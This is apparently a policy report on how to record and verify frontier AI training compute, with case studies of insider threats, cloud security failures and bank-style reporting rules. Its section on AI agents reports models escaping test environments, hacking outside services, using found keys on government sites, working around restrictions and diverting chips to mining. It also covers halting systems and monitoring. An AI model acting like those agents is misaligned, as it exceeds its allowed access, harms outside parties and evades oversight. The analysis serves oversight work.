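Anthropic trains on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI converts them all to H100 equivalents using their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations a second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. This works well enough for measuring fleets, because most chips are about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. But Nesov notes that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16. If a developer trained on Rubins in 16 bits, the 8-bit conversion would overstate its compute by a factor of more than two.

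The November export rule's measure multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, which gives an H100 the same score in either format. It would be safer to record the type and number of chips, the hours, the number format and the measured utilization than to rely on any conversion. A regulator could then convert these figures as the law required, and reconvert them if the law changed.

A legal record of training runs needs a rule for what counts as one run, so that it doesn't depend on follow-up posts. Developers train modern models in stages, often months apart. A developer may train a base model, release it, train it further on new text, release it again, and add a round of reinforcement learning each time. When Kaplan's figure came out, it was unclear whether it included reinforcement learning, and backslashN relayed a clarification on X that it did.

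FRONTIER already counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total. The natural rule is to count every operation that helped produce the final weights, from the start of the base model's training. Abandoned runs and small experiments would go in separate entries. The rule is less clear when one model generates training data for another. Counting all the compute behind the older model would greatly inflate the total for almost every new model, while counting none of it would leave out what may be a large amount of compute. Listing the compute used to generate the data as a separate item seems a reasonable compromise.

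Knowing a company's training runs can require a way to join records from several suppliers. Anthropic has rented computing power from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. If it performed 4 × 10^25 operations of a training run on Amazon's machines, 4 × 10^25 on Google's and 3 × 10^25 on CoreWeave's, the total would be above 10^26, but each supplier would have seen less than half of it.

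The developer could number each run and give that number to every supplier, which would attach it to the usage records and invoices. Whoever checked the records could then add up the run's compute without Amazon seeing Google's figures. A dishonest developer could give two suppliers different numbers for the same run. As a partial remedy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that uses 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second is on course for 10^26 operations in 90 days, and would stand out even if it left after a month. The check fails if the customer splits the work between suppliers at the same time, because the rate at each is then lower.

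The records should also distinguish the owner of a chip from its user. Google owns chips that Anthropic rents, and counting them under both names would overstate the total.

### Renters and owners

Screening by compute providers would affect developers unevenly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. By its median estimates, they accounted for just under half of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, and the labs that belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX accounted for the rest. A rule that covered only rented compute would therefore miss about half of the compute it was meant to cover, and would miss the developers with the richest parent companies.

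Renters would also have to describe their plans to suppliers that may be competitors, as Google is to Anthropic. A provider that could withhold machines until a customer had finished its checks could delay a rival's training run. Google's own lab would have neither problem. Large companies could also avoid the rule by moving sensitive work in-house, as Heim and colleagues warned, but small ones couldn't.

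Screening renters would catch some of Meta's and Google's work, because both now rent compute in addition to owning it. Starting in late 2025, Meta signed large deals to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and Google has become a customer of SpaceX. But both companies could choose which runs to put on rented machines, which OpenAI mostly can't.

Supporters of developer reporting have a good answer to these objections. Developers would have the same duty to report whether they owned or rented their chips, so they would not have to describe a training run to a competitor and would gain nothing by moving it in-house.

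Even under equal duties, the records of a developer that owns its chips would be harder to check than those of one that rents them. If Anthropic left a run out of its records, its suppliers' invoices would still show the hours. Google's chip purchases and electricity bills would show only how much computing its whole fleet could have done, and a single run of 10^26 operations is a very small part of that. A rule that treated both alike would need another way to check owners' logs, and someone other than the owner would have to do the checking.

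## Whether customer checks would catch insiders or make up for weak security

A customer check would do little to stop an employee of Google or Meta from misusing the company's machines, or foreign spies from breaking in if its security is poor. Both are reasonable worries, and people often raise them when arguing for screening even famous companies.

Suppose an engineer at Meta spends a weekend secretly training a model for a friend's start-up on 500 rented H100s. The provider's customer file correctly names Meta as the account holder. The invoice includes an extra 24,000 chip-hours, about 0.03 percent of what a training run of 10^26 operations takes. The provider probably wouldn't notice, and if it did, its records would identify only Meta. To find the engineer, an investigator would need a record of who started each job. Meta normally keeps that record, because it issues the logins and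 its software divides the rented chips among its teams. If the engineer used Meta's own machines, no provider would invoice Meta for the work.

For each documented case, it helps to ask who acted, whose access they used, and who noticed. The next question is whether an identity check, a usage record or an internal access control would have changed the outcome. An access control limits which people and programs can open which files or start which jobs.

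### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded more than 500 files containing those designs to a personal Google Cloud account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded a second Chinese company and was running it, without telling Google about either one.

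Google logged employees' file transfers, logins and badge scans, and both automated tools and human analysts checked the records for signs of trouble. If someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team would get an alert. Ding got around the badge records with a colleague's help. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment's account of an employee who scanned Ding's badge on three days in December 2023, when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour.

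On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 files he had uploaded earlier. Google found those only when it searched his network history around December 29, 19 months after the first upload. It ran the search after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

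A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding was appealing as of October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

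Even a complete identity check would have been useless here, because it would presumably have identified the customer as Linwei Ding, an employee whose identity Google had known since 2019. Ding was a customer because the account that received the stolen files was a Google Cloud account. The 2024 proposal counts anyone in the United States as a US person, so its identification program would have required little more information from him.

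A record of compute use would not have helped either, because copying documents takes almost no computing. The relevant record was the log of file transfers, which Google had but didn't search thoroughly until it received a tip about something else. A block on uploads from confidential files to personal accounts could have prevented much of the theft. A full search of his history on December 2 would have exposed the earlier uploads four weeks sooner, though he had taken the files long before then. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* fairly remarks that the August ruling doesn't exonerate Google's security.

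Ding's theft also bears on whether a developer's logs can be relied on. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole secrets about Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them into a single supercomputer. The indictment lists the design of the program that assigns AI jobs to chips, which is also the natural source of records of who ran what. Nobody accused Ding of tampering with job records, but engineers who maintain such a program are well placed to hide a job or alter its entry afterwards. A company that takes insider threats seriously would therefore copy the logs to a system that those engineers can't edit.

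### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department proposed the customer identification rule in January 2024. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security.

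The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the person is, and signs it with a key so that other systems will accept it. Anyone holding the key can forge tokens. The hackers' key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the email service accept it for government and business accounts too. This let the hackers open essentially any mailbox on the service.

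Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing these consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a large outage that year. It had no automatic system to warn staff about the age of active keys.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. State's security staff had written an alert based on a log of mailbox access, which they could see only because State paid for a premium licence. Microsoft then worked through 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key, including theft by an insider when Microsoft first made it, but nine months later it still didn't know.

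So an insider may have been involved, but the Board's findings don't depend on that. The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also described a break-in in 2021, when the same group got into Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The hackers captured the engineer's login token and used it to pose as a Microsoft employee. The Board also mentioned an intrusion disclosed in January 2024, in which another state's hackers reached Microsoft's corporate email and source code.

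Checking Microsoft as a customer would not have prevented any of this, because nobody doubted who Microsoft was. Internal controls would have helped a great deal, whether by replacing the old key on schedule or by rejecting consumer tokens for government mail.

Identity checks on other people might have helped a little. The hackers ran the operation from outside servers, and investigators later seized a virtual private server, the kind of small rented machine that the 2024 proposal was written for. If an American provider had rented it to someone using a false name, an identity check might have slowed the hackers down or given investigators a lead. This is a reason to check strangers who rent servers, but not to check Microsoft or Google.

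The Board was investigating an email intrusion, but forged tokens would also make usage records for AI training unreliable. A hacker who can log in as a real engineer can start a job that the log will attribute to that engineer. Short log retention causes a similar problem. The Board heard that the email intrusion may have begun before the published date of May 15, which was based on the usual 30-day retention of logs. If job logs are kept for a month and identity records for the two years that the 2024 proposal would require, an investigator will know who owned the account but not what happened on it.

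### Chinese engineers and American escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Only American citizens with security clearances could handle the most sensitive data, so Microsoft assigned cleared Americans, called "digital escorts", to supervise the foreign engineers and enter their commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

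The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade. ProPublica didn't find that any of the engineers had spied or sabotaged anything. The danger was that they could have, possibly under pressure from Chinese officials, who have broad legal powers to collect data. Microsoft said it had told the government about the practice, but it did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers in a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, a copy of which ProPublica obtained. Pentagon officials overlooked the arrangement through three administrations, until journalists brought it to their attention. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of ProPublica's report.

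The customer, the Pentagon, didn't know enough about its provider, Microsoft, so an identity check on the customer would have examined the wrong party. If Google rented a data center for training, it would have the same interest in knowing who maintained the machines.

Job records would have been misleading too. When an escort enters a command for someone else, the log records the escort's name, so it would have shown a cleared American doing routine maintenance. Since 2011 the government had required cloud companies to explain how they would vet staff who worked with federal data. That was the right kind of rule, but it failed because the answer left out the people whose commands the escorts were entering. A rule on AI data centers would need to explicitly require companies to state where the maintenance staff are, whom they work for, and whether their supervisors understand what they are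 doing.

In Microsoft's other security problem that summer, Chinese hackers exploited weaknesses in its SharePoint document software from as early as July 7, 2025, a day before the company's first patch, according to Microsoft's analysis as reported by ProPublica. The attack didn't involve insiders, and the remedy is better software and faster patching.

### AI agents with an employee's access

An insider can also be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. AI companies now let agents write code, run experiments and use internal tools. During training and testing, agents work on the company's machines with permissions set up by its staff. If an agent goes beyond its instructions, it does so under the company's account.

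OpenAI had several such incidents in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune 2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups it brought in, thought the agents were trying to get a better score rather than carrying out a long-term plan of their own (Fortune 2026).

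On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet and used a public chatbot service, when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

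This incident was far milder than the one in July, but it violated an assumption in the company's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe. That argument depended on the model having no access to the live internet. The company said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

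OpenAI was meanwhile investigating what its agents had done on government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

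Anthropic looked for similar problems in more than 141,000 of its past cybersecurity test runs. It found three in which its models had left the test environment and reached real systems because an outside partner had set up the network wrongly. Two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some government sites, during evaluations and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, and the incident took two months to detect and report. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

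In these cases the company's identity was never in question, and usage records would have been accurate but unhelpful. OpenAI had authorised the September run and assigned its machines, so the records would have shown an ordinary training job. The problem was a few network connections inside that job. Tighter network restrictions would have prevented the incident, and monitoring the agent's activity kept it short, but an identity check would not have helped with either.

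A case at Alibaba comes closer to supporting a role for the provider. A team there was training an agent called ROME when security alerts from Alibaba Cloud exposed unauthorised use of its training machines. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. It then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the agent was responsible and had diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency.

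Here the provider's security service noticed something the developer had missed, which is evidence for monitoring by providers, at least of traffic leaving rented machines. But the alerts only identified which machines were misbehaving, and the developer needed its own records to work out that a model was responsible. The provider and the developer also belonged to the same group, which probably made it easier to share information. The alerts didn't depend on knowing who owned or directed the customer, so a provider could offer the same service to a customer it had never screened.

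Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, much like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any time, even in the middle of a task. The comparison with employees is useful because it suggests ordinary precautions, such as giving an agent its own login and only the access its task needs. If an agent borrows an engineer's login, the log will record the agent's actions under the engineer's name, and the company will have the same problem as with the Pentagon's escorts.

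AI agents differ from human insiders in speed and number. Ding needed almost a year to copy his files. A company may run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and one of them can do a lot in the time it takes a manager to read an alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system designed for this. It tracks the jobs in which models produce output across the company's research machines, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

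Control Room also shows that a developer can keep a central, job-by-job record of what its models are doing. An outside supplier would struggle to build such a record without access to the developer's software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents containment and monitoring as layers that should back each other up. The September incident is a good argument for that approach, because the monitoring still worked when the network restrictions failed.

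### How banks handle insiders

Banks have had this problem for much longer, and they don't try to solve it by identifying customers. The suspicious-activity rule for national banks, section 21.11 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has long required a bank to report suspected crimes committed against it or through it. The threshold depends on who the suspect is:

- any amount, if the bank has good grounds to suspect one of its own directors, officers, employees or agents
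- $5,000 or more, if it can identify some other suspect
- $25,000 or more, if it can't identify anyone
- $5,000 or more for suspected money laundering or evasion of the reporting laws

A bank therefore has to report a teller who steals $200, but may not have to report a stranger who steals $4,000. The difference makes sense because a small theft by an employee may mean that the bank's controls have failed, and an employee who keeps the job can steal again. The bank normally has 30 days to report, or 60 if it has no suspect.

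Customer identification is a separate duty from reporting insiders. Microsoft is exempt from identification as a listed company, but a bank must still report a loan officer who helps someone at Microsoft embezzle money. Identifying more customers wouldn't reduce the need for the insider rule, and customer identification would be no less useful if that rule were repealed.

A similar rule for AI would require a developer to tell a regulator whenever it suspects that a person or AI agent with authorised access has misused its training machines, confidential designs or model weights, however small the damage. The July FRONTIER draft comes close because it includes reporting of unauthorised access to weights, but a definition based on weights would not have covered Ding, who took chip and software designs.

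Agents make small mistakes all the time, and if every blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page produced a report, a regulator would soon stop reading them. Banks have the same problem with suspicious-activity reports. A workable reporting duty might require individual reports only for actions that got past a control, with a short quarterly summary of failed attempts. The September incident would have qualified for an individual report, and so would Ding's first upload, if Google had found it.

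The bank rule doesn't prevent theft by itself, because a report comes after the event, but it gives the authorities a chance to see a pattern across companies. If three developers each lost a few files to employees with ties to the same start-up, none of them could see the connection alone.

### What security standards ask for

Security standards address weak security directly. The best-known one for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. A model's weights are the natural target for a thief because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

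Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker might get hold of model weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and physical break-ins. They also described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal gangs and insiders. The fifth is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and they didn't think a company could reach it without government help.

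Their near-term advice is mostly to limit access. A developer should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and cut the number of people who can reach them. It should also run a program to detect insider threats and hire outsiders to try to break in. For the longer term, they recommended hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running, so that the machine's administrator can't read them.

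Unlike a customer check, a limit on outgoing data works equally well against an engineer, a hacker with a forged token and an AI agent. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up about a terabyte. If the systems holding them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to get a full copy out over the network, which gives the security team 100 days to notice. The limit would not have stopped Ding, because his two thousand pages could be sent out in seconds, so designs need other protection.

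Customer checks would block few of the routes to stealing model weights that Nevo and colleagues list. They could help against a hostile tenant, someone who rents space in a data center to attack the other customers' machines. If Meta trains a model in a rented facility, it has good reason to want its provider to check the other tenants, but screening Meta itself does nothing to protect its weights.

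When a developer rents compute, the provider is responsible for part of the security. Meta can't put guards on a building that belongs to Oracle, and it has to trust Oracle's staff and hardware. A law could set standards for data center security directly, as Microsoft suggested in 2023 when it proposed licensing data centers. The 2024 proposal touches on security mainly through its exemption for providers with an approved program against abuse.

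Current rules on developers are looser than the RAND levels. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing fairly modest protection for its weights. Neither that law nor the more detailed European code of practice requires a company to prove to its cloud supplier that its security is adequate, and it is hard to see how a supplier would judge that. Microsoft would have passed any customer check in 2021, even though hackers were already in its corporate network.

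### Orders from the top

The company's executives ultimately have authority over all the controls described so far. If a chief executive tells the infrastructure team to train a model in secret, the engineers have legitimate access, the log shows an approved job, and the security team works for the person who gave the order. An identity check would do more harm than good here, because it would confirm that the order came from someone entitled to give it.

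None of the incidents above is of this kind, but two come close enough to be worrying, because the company itself made the decisions rather than a rogue employee who got around management. Microsoft chose to rely on engineers in China and left them out of its security plan. In September 2023, after the email intrusion, it published a probable explanation of how the key was stolen. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

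A 2016 breach at Uber is a clearer example, though from outside AI. Hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, was responsible for the controls that should have revealed the breach. Instead, he arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security at the time but didn't hear about the theft. Uber disclosed it a year later, under a new chief executive, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction in 2022.

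Secret training would once have needed more helpers than that. A large run takes dozens of engineers, any of whom might object, resign or talk. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that this protection may weaken as AI systems take over the work. An executive who can give the job to AI agents has fewer people to persuade, and the agents may be loyal to whoever controls their training. The paper is about attempts to seize political power, but its point about helpers also applies to less extreme misuse.

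Under the bank rule, management must normally tell the board of directors when the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the government. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank may not tell that person, but it must tell all the directors who are not suspects. A rule for AI developers could copy this, so that a suspicion about the chief executive could be reported without going through the chief executive. Someone inside the company would still have to be willing to file the report, which is why whistleblower protection and outside audits matter here.

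The most promising control inside the company is one that no single person can override. For example, the company could require two people from different departments to approve any job above a certain size, and automatically send the approval log to a board committee. A determined chief executive could replace the two people or weaken the rule, but doing so would leave evidence and probably alarm someone.

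If OpenAI's executives wanted to hide a run on compute rented from Oracle, they couldn't order Oracle to delete its invoices. Oracle would have no reason to think anything was wrong, so the invoices would mainly help an investigator who was already suspicious. A secret run on Google's own machines would leave no such outside record.

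## Whether a company can screen itself

When Google trains a model on its own chips, anyone who checks the run from inside works for Google. Even if Google's compute team kept an excellent log, an investigator would have no independent source to confirm it.

### Shared interests and false reports

In 2024, Heim and colleagues asked who would regulate the compute providers themselves. They worried about companies that supply their own compute, such as Google, and about developers tied to a supplier, as Anthropic is to Amazon. In both cases everyone involved profits from rapid progress in AI, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

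This argument rests on incentives, not documented cases, and it is stronger for Google than for Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon wants Anthropic to do well, but it also wants payment for every hour its chips are in use. To hide a training run from the government, the two companies would have to keep a true invoice alongside a false report, and accountants at either company might see the mismatch. Inside Google, nobody loses money if the log is wrong, and one senior manager can order it falsified without colluding with anyone.

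Where a compute provider is tied to its customer, Heim and colleagues wanted more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggested prudential rules, which are standing requirements on how a provider organises and runs its business. These rules would require enough independence between providers and their customers, and a provider might have to follow them to keep an operating licence or buy the newest AI chips. Antitrust law could also limit the partnerships with the worst incentives.

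These remedies would work better on some companies than on others. Losing access to new chips would seriously hurt Meta, which buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, but would hurt Google less because it designs most of its own. A licence gives a regulator power over both, though officials would hesitate to close a Google data center over a faulty log when thousands of other businesses run their software there. A company that supplies its own compute would have to split in two to make the supplier independent of its customer.

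### Large developers that rent

Some known domestic developers already have independent suppliers for part of their work. Many of these suppliers are "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

Epoch AI lists Meta's 2025 deals. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026), Stan's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (2026) and Scott (2026) cover later ones. The Microsoft figures come from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025), BeBeez and Parameter. The SpaceX figures come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) and The Next Web.

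| Developer | Supplier | When | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | CoreWeave | 2025 | $14.2 billion to the end of 2031 | Epoch AI |
| | CoreWeave | by July 2026 | $35 billion to 2032 | Scott |
| | Google | 2025 | $10 billion over six years | Epoch AI |
| | Oracle | 2025 | $20 billion, unconfirmed | Epoch AI |
| | Nebius | 2025 | $3 billion over five years | Epoch AI |
| | Nebius | March 2026 | up to $27 billion over five years | Bloomberg |
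| | Crusoe | June 2026 | about 1.6 gigawatts | Stan |
| **Microsoft** | Nebius | September 2025 | $19.4 billion, over 100,000 chips | Parameter |
| | Nscale | by November 2025 | about $23 billion, 200,000 chips | Bloomberg |
| | Iren | November 2025 | $9.7 billion | BeBeez |
| **Google** | SpaceX | mid-2026 | $920 million a month, 110,000 chips | The Next Web |
| **Anthropic** | SpaceX | May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, 325,000 chips | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

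Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta's AI lab rented 91,000 of its 996,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 percent. The range runs from zero to 279,000 because most of the 2025 rental deals had barely started. At full rate, those deals would cost Meta $7 billion to $8 billion a year, enough to rent 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at Epoch AI's median price of $1.34 an hour. That is more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025.

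Meta's accounts don't show its current share. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) reports $237.67 billion of binding commitments at the end of March, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers and data centers, but doesn't list the cloud portion separately. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* puts the total at $349.31 billion by the end of June.

Google probably rents only a small share of its computing power. If all 110,000 SpaceX chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s, they would add less than 6 percent to the roughly 5 million H100 equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025. Google also described the deal as bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, a product for business customers. SpaceX may therefore learn little from its invoices about how Google trains its models.

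Microsoft seems to rent machines for its own models and keep its own data centers for customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the Nebius capacity was for internal teams building language models and a consumer assistant. According to Parameter, the first models developed under Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, were trained at a CoreWeave site in Oregon. An auditor of those models could ask CoreWeave for its records. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that Microsoft also rents out some of its neocloud capacity to customers, so an invoice made out to Microsoft doesn't prove that Microsoft did the training.

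A supplier can also depend on a customer without any shared ownership, and a supplier that does might hesitate to report a discrepancy. In early 2026 one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, according to Epoch AI's analysis of CoreWeave's filings. In October 2026 Microsoft cancelled a British data center project with Nscale, another supplier, which could endanger Nscale's plans to list its shares, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. Weeks later Microsoft turned down an option to more than double its Texas lease with Nscale, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026).

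Lenders may be a useful additional source of evidence. Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). A lender in such a deal has good reason to check that the chips exist and that Microsoft is paying for them.

Lawmakers couldn't simply require every developer to rent compute from an unaffiliated company. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Unless these five rented from one another, there would not be enough compute for every developer.

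### A compute unit or a separate company

The cheapest way for a company to screen its in-house compute use is to have an internal unit assign the chips, log every job and report to someone outside the research teams. But the unit's engineers could alter the log, and an executive in charge of both the unit and the researchers could have a run logged as something else.

Colleagues who want the same chips are the most likely to notice when a project takes a large number of them. Epoch AI points to reporting on Google's struggle to divide its compute among its cloud business, Google DeepMind and other products. A cloud manager who is turning away paying customers will want to know where 40,000 chips went. But she would probably accept "a DeepMind project" as an answer, and she has no duty to tell the government.

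A company could instead put its data centers into a separate subsidiary that rents chips to the AI lab under contract. The subsidiary would issue invoices, keep its own accounts and have directors with their own legal duties. Falsifying the record would require both companies to cooperate, but the parent could arrange that fairly easily if it controls both boards. The subsidiary's accountants might notice chip hours that nobody paid for, and so might tax officials, who examine the prices that related companies charge each other. But they probably wouldn't notice if the lab had used the hours for a different model.

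Outside co-owners would help a little, but investors in a data center mostly care about collecting rent. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will have outside co-owners, according to Epoch AI.

Ramzanali proposes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, which would make the compute provider and the AI developer separate companies. He cites earlier laws that separated railroads from coal mines and banks from commerce. By contrast, *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) found that the big cloud companies had so far been good for competition in AI on balance. It recommends judging case by case whether one company's ownership of several stages of production does harm. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind that paper, though Meyers and Bourreau take sole responsibility for its views.

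A forced sale is a disproportionate way to get reliable training records, because Congress would have to break up three of the world's largest companies.

### How banks deal with their affiliates

Banking law offers a milder model, because Congress wrote it on the assumption that related companies do each other favours. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit what a bank may do for its affiliates, such as its parent company or an investment firm with the same parent. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, plus certain other dealings, may not exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, or 20 percent for all affiliates combined. The bank must take collateral for the loans, and its dealings with affiliates must be on terms at least as good for the bank as an unrelated company would offer.

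A company's records on its own lab could be checked against its records on an outside customer. Google already bills Anthropic for rented chips, so it must keep records of Anthropic's use. A rule could require Google to keep the same records, in the same form, on its own lab, and an examiner could compare the two files for gaps. Meta has had no cloud customers to compare with, but that may change, since Mark Zuckerberg hinted at a cloud business in July, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*.

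The rest of the bank model fits badly. The limits exist to stop affiliates from draining money out of a bank, whereas the aim here is only to know about in-house development, which capping the lab's use at 10 percent of the company's chips would cripple. Examiners can also find a bad loan to a bank's parent because the bank eventually shows a loss, but a false training record causes no loss that would reveal it.

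The bank rules also apply only between legally separate companies. The law doesn't recognise lending between two departments of the same bank, so a rule copied from banking wouldn't cover a lab and a data center team within one company. The rule would have to cover internal use explicitly, or the company would first have to create a separate subsidiary.

### Auditors, chip sales and electricity

An outside auditor is more independent than the company's own staff, but the company could still give the auditor a doctored log or leave a building off its list of sites. An auditor who wants next year's contract also has a reason to be less thorough. A regulator could reduce that temptation by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on developers.

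To find hidden runs, the auditor also has to start from the machines, by choosing a chip and an hour at random and asking what was running on it. Checking log entries against the machines would only confirm that the logged runs took place, and a hidden run has no honest entry to check.

A regulator could also compare the company's totals with evidence that outsiders hold. Chip sellers know what they shipped, utilities know how much electricity a site used, and developers might have to declare large clusters again, as Executive Order 14110 once required. Heim and colleagues suggested a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, and spot checks on the clusters that companies declare. To fake this evidence, a developer would need help from a chipmaker or a utility, and a regulator comparing the figures would notice if only one had changed.

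Outside evidence works best on large physical things. In November 2026, satellite images helped trace construction delays at Microsoft's neocloud suppliers, after Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the delays were holding down spending (ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Business Insider). But such images can't show what the chips inside a data center are doing.

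Electricity use is not much better for finding a single run. A run of 10^26 operations on 38,000 H100s draws about 55 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server and other equipment. Epoch AI allows for a rounding error of up to 50 megawatts either way in OpenAI's disclosed figure of 1.9 gigawatts, which is about as much as the whole run would draw. Hourly meter readings from each building would be more precise, but ordinary work can use the same amount of power.

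Checks on chip purchases are weaker for a company that designs its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from its TPUs. Nvidia sells to many companies and has no particular reason to hide a sale to one of them. But Broadcom builds TPUs to Google's order, and would risk losing an important customer if it reported more than it had to. The designer is also the main source of information on a chip's speed and power use. Amazon hasn't published official power figures for its Trainium2 servers, so Epoch AI had to estimate them.

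The check still partly works, because Google relies on other companies to make its chips. A registry that covered contract manufacturers as well as sellers would record most of those chips. It would also have to track each chip beyond its first delivery. As Epoch AI explains, chip vendors often book a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data center until months later.

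### The record of one training run

The best arrangement would be for an internal unit to keep the log and an outside auditor to test it. Chip sales and electricity bills would limit how much could be missing from the log. Putting the data centers into a subsidiary would add paperwork but little independence.

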